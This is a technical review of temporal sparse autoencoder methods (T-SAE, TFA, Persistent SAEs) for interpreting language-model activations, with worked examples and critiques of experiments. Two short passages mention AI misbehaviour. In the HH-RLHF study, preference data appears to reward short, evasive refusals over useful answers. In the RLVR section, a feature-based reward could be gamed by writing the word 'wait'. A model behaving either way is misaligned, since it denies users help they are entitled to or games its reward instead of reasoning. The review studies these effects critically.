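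The argument proves that switching happens somewhere, but not that it happens often. In this example, a randomly placed pair of activations 0.2° apart falls on different sides of a boundary only 2% of the time. The argument also depends on the number of dimensions around a single point, which d(t) doesn't measure. So the rise in d(t) doesn't show that a typical SAE's budget is too small late in a text.

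Something similar seems to happen in video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to DINOv2, an image model, on successive frames. The top-k step can select entirely different features for the same part of the picture even when that part has barely changed. A feature for a hand pushing an object may be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's activations and 0.277 for the SAE's features.

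But thresholding alone could cause a drop of that size. If two Gaussian signals have a correlation of 0.435 and we record only whether each is above its average, the correlation falls to 0.29. The features are less steady than the activations, but the figures don't show that switching between similar features is the reason.

### A property of a whole passage

A property such as "this is a legal contract" holds for a whole passage, so one would expect its feature to be active throughout. In a standard SAE, the feature may instead turn on and off within the passage in a pattern that looks arbitrary, which is called spurious localization. This can mislead a researcher who tries to work out what distinguishes the tokens where the feature is active, because the difference may have nothing to do with contracts.

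One explanation is that the penalty counts a feature again at every token where it is active. A feature with a strength of 1 on all 200 tokens of a passage adds 200λ to the penalty, although it conveys a single fact. A method that could record the fact once and carry it forward would add only λ, and could represent more of what is new at each token for the same total penalty.

But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because using the feature at 200 tokens also reduces the reconstruction error at each of them. Both the penalty and the reduction in error grow with the length of the passage, so the outcome depends on the property's strength at each token. If a feature's direction doesn't overlap with the others, the L1 penalty shrinks a true strength s to s − λ/2, or to zero if that is negative. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the property has strengths of 0.08, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.30 at four successive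 tokens. The SAE's strengths are then 0, 0.05, 0 and 0.20, so the feature is active only at the second and fourth tokens, even though the property was present at all four.

TopK SAEs don't have this penalty, but they keep only the k strongest features at each token. A rare name can activate several stronger features and push the contract feature out of the top k, even if the contract feature is as strong as it was one token earlier.

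*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that the conceptual features of per-token SAEs often activate at scattered positions across a context instead of varying smoothly. This scattered activity isn't necessarily spurious, because a language model may store information about a passage at particular tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which punctuation and other function-like tokens carried substantial contextual information. Determining whether the scatter is spurious requires looking at the activations between the tokens where the feature is active.

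### How long a feature's signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, who wrote *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a score that makes use of these tokens. For a feature j with direction fⱼ, let pⱼ(t) = fⱼ·xₜ be the projection of the activation onto that direction. It has a value at every token, whether or not the feature is active there. The persistence score measures how much of the projection's increase remains τ tokens after the feature was active:

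Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ(t+τ) | j active at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ(t) | j active at t] − E[pⱼ])

Here E means an average over tokens. If the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 at the position 16 tokens later, then Rⱼ(16) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the whole increase remains, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average over all tokens.

They computed the score for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at distances from 1 to 512 tokens. They left out rare features, and also features whose projection hardly rose when the feature was active, since dividing by a tiny increase would make the score meaningless.

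The shuffled documents used for comparison join sentences from different Pile documents, with no two consecutive sentences from the same source. Each sentence remains coherent, but the document has no continuing subject. If features persisted only because of links within sentences, the natural and shuffled documents would have similar scores.

The median score fell roughly as a power of the distance between tokens, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in shuffled ones. By these fits, the score at 64 tokens is about 26% of the score at one token in natural documents, but only 2% to 3% in shuffled documents. In natural documents, the score was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens. Individual features differed widely in how long they lasted, so Luo and colleagues designed the Persistent SAE, which learns a decay rate for each feature.

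This is good evidence against independence, and it concerns single features, whereas the projection test combines them all. It is weaker evidence that the language model retains information about earlier tokens. A document about proteins mentions them repeatedly, so a model that responded only to the current word could also produce high scores in natural documents and low scores in shuffled ones.

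The score also cannot show whether scattered features are spurious, because its average includes later tokens where the same feature is active again. Averaging only over later tokens where the feature is inactive would be a better test. A high projection there would mean that the property was still present and the SAE had failed to represent it.

### What attention has already supplied

An SAE may not need to look at neighbouring tokens, because attention has already brought information from earlier ones into the current activation. An encoder that reads only this activation can still find a feature for the topic or the speaker. The speaker model of Bhalla and colleagues similarly assumes that one could in principle recover the slow variables from any single activation.

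A second experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this reply, although they present it as evidence that standard SAEs leave out temporal information. They tried to improve a standard SAE's reconstruction by adding the feature strengths from τ tokens earlier:

x̂ₜ′ = x̂ₜ + Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ(t−τ) fⱼ

They fitted one weight wⱼ per feature on 200 documents and tested the weights on 100 others. At a distance of one token, the weights removed 0.89% of the reconstruction error for the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, 0.61% for the Matryoshka SAE on Pythia, and about 0.40% for both SAEs on Gemma. The gains shrank with distance, to about 0.02% at 16 tokens on Gemma.

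The effect is real but tiny. Strengths from shuffled text never improved the reconstruction, and between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, as one would expect if features tend to continue from one token to the next. But the SAE's reconstruction already contained most of what the previous token's features could add in this way. The correction is very limited, because it uses one earlier token at a time and lets each feature contribute only along its own direction, so a more flexible use of the context might recover more.

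The reply also has a limit, because a language model doesn't have to copy all of the context into every activation. Until its last attention layer, it can leave a fact at the token where the fact appeared and retrieve it only when it is needed at a later token. An encoder can't find the fact in an activation that doesn't contain it yet.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features reflect the context in an activation well. Lubana and colleagues tested this on children's stories of up to 100 tokens. They used a Fourier transform to split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with about half of the signal's energy. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in the SAE's features matched the pattern in each part, with a score of 1 meaning the patterns were the same. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all scored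 0.54 against the fast part, but only 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part. The features therefore contain some slow information, but represent it less faithfully than the fast information.

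## Separating meaning from syntax by how slowly they change

A standard SAE's loss doesn't encourage a feature to stay active from one token to the next. Bhalla and colleagues think this is why so many SAE features respond to trivial properties of single words. When they searched one public Matryoshka SAE, they found dozens of features active specifically on the word "the". Their alternative, the Temporal SAE (T-SAE), trains one group of features to have similar activations on adjacent tokens and leaves the rest free to change. This separates features by how quickly they change, which separates meaning from syntax only if meaning changes more slowly, as their speaker model assumes.

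### Two groups of features

A T-SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a BatchTopK SAE. In the main experiments it has about 16,000 features and a budget of 20 active features per token on average. The first 20% of the features form the high-level group and the other 80% form the low-level group. The loss has two reconstruction terms:

loss_high = ‖x − c − Σⱼ≤ₕ aⱼfⱼ‖²

loss_all = ‖x − c − Σⱼ≤ₘ aⱼfⱼ‖²

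Here h is the number of high-level features and m is the total number of features. On its own, this is a two-stage Matryoshka SAE. It assumes that the high-level variables nearly determine the activation, because the high-level features have to reconstruct it alone. The low-level features reduce the remaining error, and nothing trains them specifically to capture syntax. The published formula weights the two terms equally, but *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which retrained T-SAEs for a comparison, used weights of 0.2 for the high-level term and 0.8 for the other.

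The decoder adds the two groups' contributions. One version of the paper states the matching assumption by writing the mixing function as a sum, g(h, l) = g_H(h) + g_L(l). Language often violates this assumption. In "The old man the boats", the meaning of "man" depends on whether it is a noun or a verb, so part of its activation presumably depends on meaning and grammar jointly. A T-SAE would need an extra feature for that combination, and nothing in the speaker model determines which group that feature belongs in.

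### The contrastive term

The third term in the loss makes the high-level features change slowly. Each training example is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a batch contains N pairs, shuffled so that they come from many texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level strengths at the later token of pair i and those at the earlier token of pair j. It ranges from 0, when the two tokens share no active high-level feature, to 1, when their strengths are proportional. The term is

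contrast = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) − (1/N) Σⱼ log(exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ))

The first half of the term measures how well each later token can be matched to its neighbour among the N earlier tokens, and the second half measures how well each earlier token can be matched to its later neighbour. The full loss adds this term to the reconstruction terms with a weight α, which Bhalla and colleagues set to 1.

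For example, a batch might have two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 between tokens from the same text and 0.1 between tokens from different texts. The exponentials are 2.46 and 1.11, so the true neighbour's share of the total is 2.46/3.57, or 69%. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371 in each direction.

Now suppose the SAE gives every token in every text the same high-level strengths. Neighbours are then perfectly similar, but so are all other pairs of tokens. The true neighbour gets a probability of only 50%, and the loss rises to log 2 = 0.693 in each direction. A loss that only penalised differences between neighbours would be zero here, but the contrastive term penalises this solution because it also compares tokens from different texts.

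The penalty for collapse is limited, though. Perfect separation, with a similarity of 1 for matching pairs and 0 for all others, lowers the loss by less than 1 in each direction compared with collapse, whatever the batch size. With 1,000 pairs, the loss is 6.91 under collapse and 5.91 under perfect separation. Even with a batch of two, perfect separation leaves a loss of 0.313 in each direction. The balance between slowness and reconstruction therefore depends on α and on the scale of the activations, which determines the size of the reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the usual contrastive loss, designed for vectors that can point in opposite directions, may not suit sparse, non-negative strengths. For future work, they suggest a simpler linear loss that would raise the similarity of neighbours relative to the batch average.

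### What the term rewards

The term favours any property that neighbouring tokens share and tokens in other texts lack. The subject of a text is one such property, but so are its language, its layout, the name of its main character and its author's frequent use of semicolons. The term contains no information about topics, so two texts about photosynthesis in the same batch count as a mismatch, and a feature for plant biology that is active in both slightly raises the loss.

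Because the term compares only adjacent tokens, it also strongly favors a sentence-long feature over a two-token one, but barely favors a document-long feature over a sentence-long one. A feature active for n consecutive tokens appears in n + 1 adjacent pairs and is active on both tokens in n − 1 of them. That is 33% of the pairs for n = 2, 90% for n = 20, and 99% for n = 200.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes concepts with scattered activity, which may not fit this scheme. If the language model really stores a concept only at certain tokens, the contrastive term will push it out of the high-level group, however abstract it is.

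### Topic, question and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. For comparison, they trained BatchTopK SAEs and two-stage Matryoshka SAEs with the same number of features and the same budget. The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative baseline because it has the same 20/80 split and lacks only the contrastive term.

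The main test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and gave every token three labels:

- The subject category, such as "High School European History", stands for semantics.
- The identity of the question that the token came from stands for context.
- The part of speech, assigned by a standard language-processing program, stands for syntax.

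They then trained probes on 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and on all features at once. On both models, the T-SAE did clearly better than the other SAEs on category and question identity, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern held on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by subject. In a two-dimensional map of the high-level features, tokens from the same question and the same subject formed clusters, while in maps of the low-level features and of the Matryoshka SAE, tokens clustered mainly by part of speech.

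The three results deserve different weight. The question-identity test is very close to the training objective, since the contrastive term already trains the high-level features to match tokens from the same text and distinguish them from tokens in other texts. Good accuracy shows that this ability carries over from the Pile to exam questions, but it reveals little about which information identifies the question, which might be its subject or just an unusual number in the answer options.

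The category result is better evidence, because the loss never groups different texts on the same subject and even pushes them apart a little. But every token of a question has the same category, so a probe trained on some of a question's tokens can classify the others correctly by recognising the question. Only a test on entirely new questions would rule this out.

Part of speech is a narrow stand-in for syntax. It usually depends on the current word and one or two neighbours, so it changes quickly. A T-SAE may well put slower syntax, such as a narrative's tense, in the high-level group, and faster-changing meaning, such as a brief negation, in the low-level group. Testing such cases would show whether the method separates meaning from syntax or only slow properties from fast ones. The three labels can't distinguish these possibilities because their topics all change slowly and their syntax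 all changes quickly.

The tests also don't cover intent or personal habits of speech, although both appear in the speaker model that motivates the method. Exam questions are poorly suited to testing either, since nearly all have the same purpose and a similar style. A better dataset would have several people each writing about several subjects, sometimes to inform and sometimes to persuade. The T-SAE might do well on such a test and still mix topic, style and intent in its high-level group.

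### Is syntax confined to the low-level group?

Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes on each group separately. The T-SAE's high-level features predicted category and question identity better than its low-level features did. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the predictive power on every task came from the first group, and the second group was much less predictive even of part of speech.

The T-SAE paper describes the model's division of features into two groups as disentanglement, but its appendix reports that syntactic information was spread equally between them. Either group can identify parts of speech on its own. The separation is therefore one-sided, with topic and context concentrated in the slow, high-level group and syntax present in both.

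The high-level features retain some syntax because the loss trains them to reconstruct each activation on their own, and the activations for "plants" and "convert" differ partly in grammar. Keeping some fast-changing information in the high-level group lowers the reconstruction error, while removing it can reduce the contrastive term by only a limited amount. Anyone who wants to monitor a text's meaning while ignoring its grammar therefore can't simply discard the low-level features and assume that the rest are free of syntax.

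### The cost in reconstruction and interpretability

The T-SAE gives up very little on the standard measures. Lower smoothness scores mean smoother features.

| Model and method | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
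| Pythia-160m, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The interpretability scores have standard deviations of about 0.16 across features, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that both scoring steps are very noisy. Their T-SAE features are about as easy to describe as other SAE features, though perhaps slightly harder on Pythia.

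In the smoothness columns, the T-SAE's high-level features are smoother than the Matryoshka SAE's first group, and its low-level features are less smooth than the second group. The dictionaries as a whole hardly differ in smoothness, so the contrastive term seems mostly to have sorted fast and slow features into different groups.

This score has a weakness as a measure of persistence. For each feature that is active somewhere in a text, it takes the largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and then averages over features. A feature that switches on once and stays on for 100 tokens can get the same score as one that switches on and off at every token, because only the largest change counts.

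Three other measures, apparently on Gemma, take the whole sequence into account. A wavelet measure repeatedly splits the signal into local averages and local differences, then compares the power of the differences with that of the averages. The high-level group scored 3.85 on this measure, against 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's first group. A measure based on averages over eight tokens gave 3.17 against 5.87. A Fourier measure, which compares the upper half of the frequency range with the lower half, gave nearly equal scores of 0.75 and 0.77. Two of the three measures therefore show a large shift towards slower change, as one would hope, since the training loss rewards it.

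Bhalla and colleagues joined a Latin passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita, then plotted each SAE's strongest features across the combined text. The T-SAE's top five included "non-English text" and "worship and spiritual practices", which rose and fell with the relevant passages. The Matryoshka SAE's strongest features included sentence endings and the word "the", and they fluctuated throughout all three passages. The T-SAE's plot is more useful for skimming a long document, but this is a single example, and joining such different texts produces unusually sharp boundaries.

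Adding the contrastive term did not reduce feature absorption. The mean absorption fraction was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a negligible difference given standard deviations of 0.16. According to the accompanying text, the T-SAE had fewer split features, but in the table it had slightly more (2.19 versus 1.96).

The main practical drawback is memory use. Each batch must also include the activations of the preceding tokens, so the same hardware can process only smaller batches. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bhalla and colleagues trained for only 20% of the usual steps and judged the result only by two-dimensional maps, which resembled those for the smaller models.

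### Changing the partner and the split

The ablations change one part of the method at a time. They used Pythia-160m and five-feature probes on MMLU, and each number is the difference from the normal T-SAE.

| Change | Category | Question identity | Part of speech | High-level smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, up to 24 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
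| Make 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Make 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Penalise the squared difference between neighbours instead | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

Choosing a more distant partner is a stricter test of persistence, since a feature that lasts only two or three tokens is no longer rewarded much. This choice made the question much easier to identify, but not its category. If the contrastive term worked by finding topics, we would expect both to improve. The result suggests instead that the more persistent features track whatever distinguishes one text from another, even when the texts share a subject.

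A part-of-speech probe free to choose features from both the high-level and low-level groups lost 0.08 to 0.10 in accuracy when the contrastive pressure covered longer distances or more features. This suggests that the method did more than move syntactic information from the high-level group to the low-level one, since that alone should have left the probe's accuracy unchanged. The information may still be there, but spread over more than five features and so harder to read. Bhalla and colleagues sensibly conclude that the right choice depends on which features a researcher wants to find.

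Despite its label, the "No Contrastive" row at the bottom of the paper's table still uses a temporal loss. It replaces the contrastive term with the squared difference between neighbouring high-level strengths. This loss lacks the comparison with other texts, and the weaker results support including that comparison. Although the replacement loss directly penalises changes between neighbours, the smoothness figure for the high-level features rises by 0.07 to about 0.16, which is less smooth than the Matryoshka SAE's 0.12. The paper doesn't explain this odd result.

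### Steering with slow features

Steering usually adds a feature's direction at every output token. If the feature is naturally active only on isolated tokens, this creates a pattern that never occurs naturally, and the model often repeats one word. Steering should work better with features that are active throughout a passage.

Bhalla and colleagues compared three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B: their T-SAE, their own Matryoshka SAE, and a public one from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts trained SAEs. They chose about 30 concepts, such as medical case reports and cryptography, and looked for a matching feature in each SAE. They tried nine strengths between 10 and 15,000. The language model Llama-3.3-70B then graded each output from 0 to 3 for the concept's presence and separately for coherence, and the researchers checked its grading by hand.

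The T-SAE offered the best trade-off, producing more coherent text at comparable levels of success. It also tolerated a wider range of strengths. At the highest strength in the published examples, the T-SAE's feature for medical case reports still produced a readable description of a patient, while the corresponding Matryoshka SAE feature produced a long run of repeated digits.

This is useful evidence that the features can control the output, but the comparison was not very even. The grader judged each SAE against its own feature's description, and the descriptions of matched features sometimes differed a lot. For example, one T-SAE feature was described as "words related to Colorado or colon", while its counterpart on Neuronpedia was described as "references to the state of Ohio". The public SAE's descriptions were also more specific, which Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge could have lowered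 its score.

The choice of features may matter even more. The published list gives 29 features for each SAE and their positions in the dictionary. If the first 20% of the dictionary holds the high-level features, as the method specifies, 22 of the T-SAE's 29 features belong to that group. Only 15 of the 29 features from the paper's own Matryoshka SAE belong to its first group. Since early Matryoshka features tend to be more general, part of the T-SAE's advantage could come from comparing general features with specific ones. Steering with only first-group features from both SAEs would help isolate the effect of the contrastive term.

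### A study of preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also used the T-SAE to look for patterns in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of paired chatbot replies, with people's choices between them. Developers use these choices to train models to be helpful and harmless. For the first 1,000 pairs in the harmlessness part, the team averaged each feature's strength over each reply and listed the features that were most active in rejected replies compared with chosen ones.

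Some of the top features were expected, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others had no obvious connection to harm, including "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". When they read the replies behind these features, they found that the rejected replies tended to be longer, averaging 49.2 tokens compared with 37.8 for the chosen ones. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). Differences in the unexpected features also correlated more strongly with the difference in length than differences in the crime and violence features did.

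They think people often had to choose between a harmful reply and a useless one, and chose the useless one. When a user asked how a Ponzi scheme works, for instance, the chosen reply was "Sure, let's talk about it" and the rejected one was a long explanation. A model trained on such choices could learn that short, evasive answers are good in themselves.

Counting tokens would have revealed the same difference in length without an SAE, but only if someone had thought to compare lengths. The study shows that a list of features can suggest hypotheses that simpler statistics then confirm, which is a reasonable use for features whose exact meaning is uncertain.

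This comparison is weaker evidence for the contrastive term because the other SAE, a public one from Neuronpedia, has about twice as many features as the T-SAE and its training differed in other ways. Its top features included "specific bicycle components" and "terms related to data management". The T-SAE's list also had unhelpful entries. "Varied text concepts" ranked first by a wide margin, and the top 15 included "phone numbers" and "the word the".

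### Later uses and a harder test

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* later extended the contrastive idea from text to video, applying it to successive frames and, in one variant, to neighbouring parts of the same frame. The contrastive loss competed with reconstruction for the limited number of active features, so adjusting its weight traded faithful reconstructions against features that suit particular tasks.

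*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a T-SAE to study reinforcement learning on maths problems with automatically checked answers. The researchers applied the same T-SAE to a language model at successive stages of training and tracked features related to reasoning. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. The researchers then used the features in training, giving tokens more weight according to how the reasoning features change in later sentences. When all of the model's attempts at a problem receive the same score, and so don't show which was better, their method also substitutes a reward based on the features.

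Such a reward works only to the extent that the features track reasoning. If a feature that seems to represent reconsidering a plan actually responds to the word "wait", rewarding it could teach the model to write "wait" more often. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether T-SAE features depend on particular words in this way. They trained several SAEs on the same billion tokens of activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. These included a T-SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and new designs that encode the average activation of a whole chunk of text.

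One task was to match a chunk with its neighbour from the same document, even though the two shared few words. With the T-SAE, the correct chunk was among the top five candidates 64.1% of the time, the best result for any SAE that encodes single tokens. An SAE trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk reached 77.0%. The T-SAE's lead over BatchTopK fits its training, because its loss trains it to recognise tokens from the same text, and this task again tests that.

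For reasoning, Wang and colleagues picked one feature from each SAE for each of five patterns, including planning and backtracking (abandoning one approach and trying another). They fixed a detection threshold for each feature and tested it on new passages. On the original wording, the T-SAE detected more of the reasoning passages than any other SAE. They then rewrote the passages to remove verbal cues such as "wait" while keeping the reasoning. On the rewritten passages, the T-SAE's backtracking feature detected fewer than 5%, and the BatchTopK SAE's did no better. An SAE trained to reconstruct the chunk's own average detected 66%.

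Backtracking is a hard case for a T-SAE because it is an event that often ends within a sentence, while the contrastive term favours conditions that last. Although backtracking is clearly semantic, the T-SAE's best feature for it depended almost entirely on particular words.

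## Separating what the context predicts from what a token adds

A T-SAE's loss compares neighbouring tokens, but its encoder still reads one activation at a time. *Priors in Time* proposes an encoder that reads the earlier activations as well. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), rebuilds as much of an activation as it can from the ones before it, then applies an SAE to the remainder. Each token therefore gets two codes, where a code is a list of strengths for all the features in the dictionary. (The conference version uses the name "Temporal SAE", although this is a different method from the T-SAE of Bhalla and colleagues.)

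### Rebuild, subtract, encode

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. For the token at position t, TFA has five steps:

1. Multiply each activation up to position t by Dᵀ, which measures how strongly it points along each direction, and apply a linear map and a ReLU. Call the result φ(Dᵀx).
2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token's result with those of the earlier tokens, and form a weighted combination of the earlier ones. This is the predictable code pₜ.
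3. Decode the predictable code and subtract it from the activation, leaving xₜ − Dpₜ.
4. Encode this remainder with a TopK or BatchTopK SAE to get the new code nₜ.
5. Add the two codes together and decode the sum with the same dictionary.

In symbols:

pₜ = attention(φ(Dᵀxₜ); φ(Dᵀx₁), …, φ(Dᵀxₜ₋₁))

nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

x̂ₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

loss = (1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(nₜ)]

Here σ is the TopK or BatchTopK step and R is the sparsity penalty. Only the new code has to be sparse. The predictable code can use any number of features, but all its content has to come from earlier tokens.

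Suppose two perpendicular directions stand for "biology" and "plural", and the current activation has strengths of 3 and 2 along them. Three earlier tokens had biology strengths of 3, 3 and 2 and no plural strength. If attention gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, TFA's predictable code has a biology strength of 2.8. Its sparse code only has to represent the remainder, which is 0.2 of biology and 2 of plural. If limited to one feature, it keeps "plural", and the total squared error is 0.04. A standard SAE with the same limit would keep "biology" and lose "plural", for an error of 4.

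The current activation helps choose TFA's attention weights, so the predictable code contains what the method can retrieve from the context once it has the current token. The word "predictable" is slightly too strong, because TFA doesn't forecast an activation before the token arrives. For example, in a story with two characters, the token "Maya" can direct attention to earlier mentions of Maya, even if the earlier text gave no way to tell which character the next sentence would name.

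TFA also keeps part of the independence assumption it was designed to remove. The penalty on nₜ is still a sum over tokens, so the implied prior treats the new code as independent from one token to the next. This is weaker than assuming independence for the whole code, but Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably dispute even this. Hard-to-predict tokens tend to cluster. For example, an unfamiliar surname may contain four of them, and a change of subject may produce a whole sentence of them.

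### Reconstruction on Gemma

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three standard SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens of text from the Pile. They also trained a version of TFA without the new code to measure how well activations can be reconstructed from the context alone. The table gives the variance explained on three kinds of text.

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
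|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| TopK SAE | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TFA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TFA trained without the new code | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Full TFA, predictable part alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Full TFA, new part alone | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

TFA matches the best SAE on reconstruction, which is enough to show that it is a workable decomposition. The match isn't evidence that the temporal assumption improves reconstruction, because TFA adds a dense code and an attention layer to the sparse code, and might have been expected to do clearly better with them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* later reported that TFA explained less variance than BatchTopK with 20 sparse features per token.

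### Most of the length, little of the variance

The predictable part accounts for 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's norm (its length as a vector) but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. The figures can differ this much because variance excludes whatever is the same at every token, which the norm includes.

Suppose half of all activations are (8, 2), the other half are (8, −2), and the context doesn't predict which one occurs. The predictable part of each activation is then (8, 0), with a norm of 8, and the new part is (0, 2) or (0, −2), with a norm of 2. The predictable part makes up 80% of the sum of the two norms but explains none of the variance, because it is the same for every activation.

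In Gemma, the predictable part explains some variance, so it contains more than a constant, but it is hard to tell from the norm how much more. Subtracting the average activation before computing the norms would give a better estimate. Lubana and colleagues describe the 80% as in line with their earlier projection test, in which 500 tokens of context captured up to 80% of the variance. That agreement means little, because the first figure is a share of norm and the second is a share of variance.

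They also report a normalised squared error for each part on its own, about 0.5 for the predictable part and 4 for the new part. The ranking fits the explanation above, since squared error also counts the constant. The value of 4 is puzzling, though, because the two parts were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of −0.02. If two perpendicular parts add up to the activation, omitting one can't leave an error larger than the activation's squared length.

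In the table, the predictable part explains 29% to 40% of the variance when it is trained alone, but 18 to 23 percentage points less in the full method. The context could have supplied that missing information, but it ends up in the new code instead. Anyone interpreting the two codes therefore can't assume that the new code contains only new information.

This happens because the loss measures only the total reconstruction, so either part can supply it. Early in training the new part dominates, since encoding an activation is easier than rebuilding it from other activations. After an unstable phase, the predictable part accounts for most of the norm. In some runs the new part then suddenly became dominant again, leaving the predictable part useless. This reversal was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama-3.1-8B until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest a loss with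 two terms, one that trains the predictable part to reconstruct the activation on its own and one that trains the new part to reconstruct only the remainder. This would probably also reduce the predictable information in the new code.

### Slow signals and story events

In the Fourier test that Lubana and colleagues ran on short children's stories, standard SAEs matched the fast part of the activations better than the slow part. The boundary between the two parts is at one cycle per 20 tokens. The table adds the scores for TFA's two codes, where 1 would be a perfect match:

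| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TFA, predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, new code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The two codes separate slow from fast very cleanly, with no term for speed in the loss. But an average over many earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the tokens are, because each new token changes it only slightly. A running average of the activations might therefore also score well on the slow part. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, which would show how much of the 0.75 comes from what the attention layer has learned.

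The word "and" occurs seven times in a story about a baby who finds a case of jewels in a shop. The standard SAEs grouped these tokens together, although they come from different moments in the story. The predictable code grouped each "and" with the words around it, and the resulting clusters roughly matched the story's events. Plotted in three dimensions, the predictable codes formed a smooth path with a tortuosity of 2.8 (lower is straighter). The raw activations had a tortuosity of 77, and the SAEs had 87 or more.

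For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes of event. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program. GPT-5 also marked the event boundaries, and the researchers checked them informally. They subtracted each story's average code from the codes of its tokens, then compared pairs of tokens. The predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for two in different events. The SAE codes and the new codes generally had low similarity in both cases.

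Distance could explain part of this difference. If two consecutive events each last 30 tokens, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, while two tokens from different events are 30 apart. Any code that drifts slowly through a story will therefore be more similar within events, even if event boundaries don't affect it. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary. The sharp blocks in the published similarity maps do suggest that the code changes at boundaries. But these stories are an easy case, because a switch from a fairy tale to Python changes the format as well as the event.

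### The old man the boat

Lubana and colleagues took garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, and clustered the tokens by the similarity of their codes. With standard SAEs, the clusters followed the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a noun phrase. Clustering by the predictable code linked "man" to "the boat", as in the correct reading.

The code for "man" can't reflect the correct reading. The model's activation for that token is the same as in "The old man sat down", and TFA can't correct it because its attention layer reads only earlier tokens. Any sign of the correct reading has to appear at the second "the" or at "boat", whose predictable codes can draw on the code for "man".

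The quantitative test used 50 garden-path sentences from GPT-5 and an unambiguous control for each. Some controls change the subject, as in "The sailors man the boat". Others add punctuation, so that "The old train the young fight" becomes "The old train, the young fight". The researchers averaged the codes over the subject phrase ("The old"), the verb ("man") and the object phrase ("the boat"), then measured the similarity between these averages. They reasoned that the correct reading can't be known before the object appears, so the verb should be about as similar to the subject in garden-path sentences as in the controls, and it should be more similar to the object than to the subject.

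The predictable code met both conditions. According to the conference version, its verb-subject similarity was 0.47 in one kind of sentence and 0.44 in the other, and its verb-object similarity was 0.85 and 0.79. The TopK SAE's verb-subject similarity varied far more, at 0.09 and 0.38.

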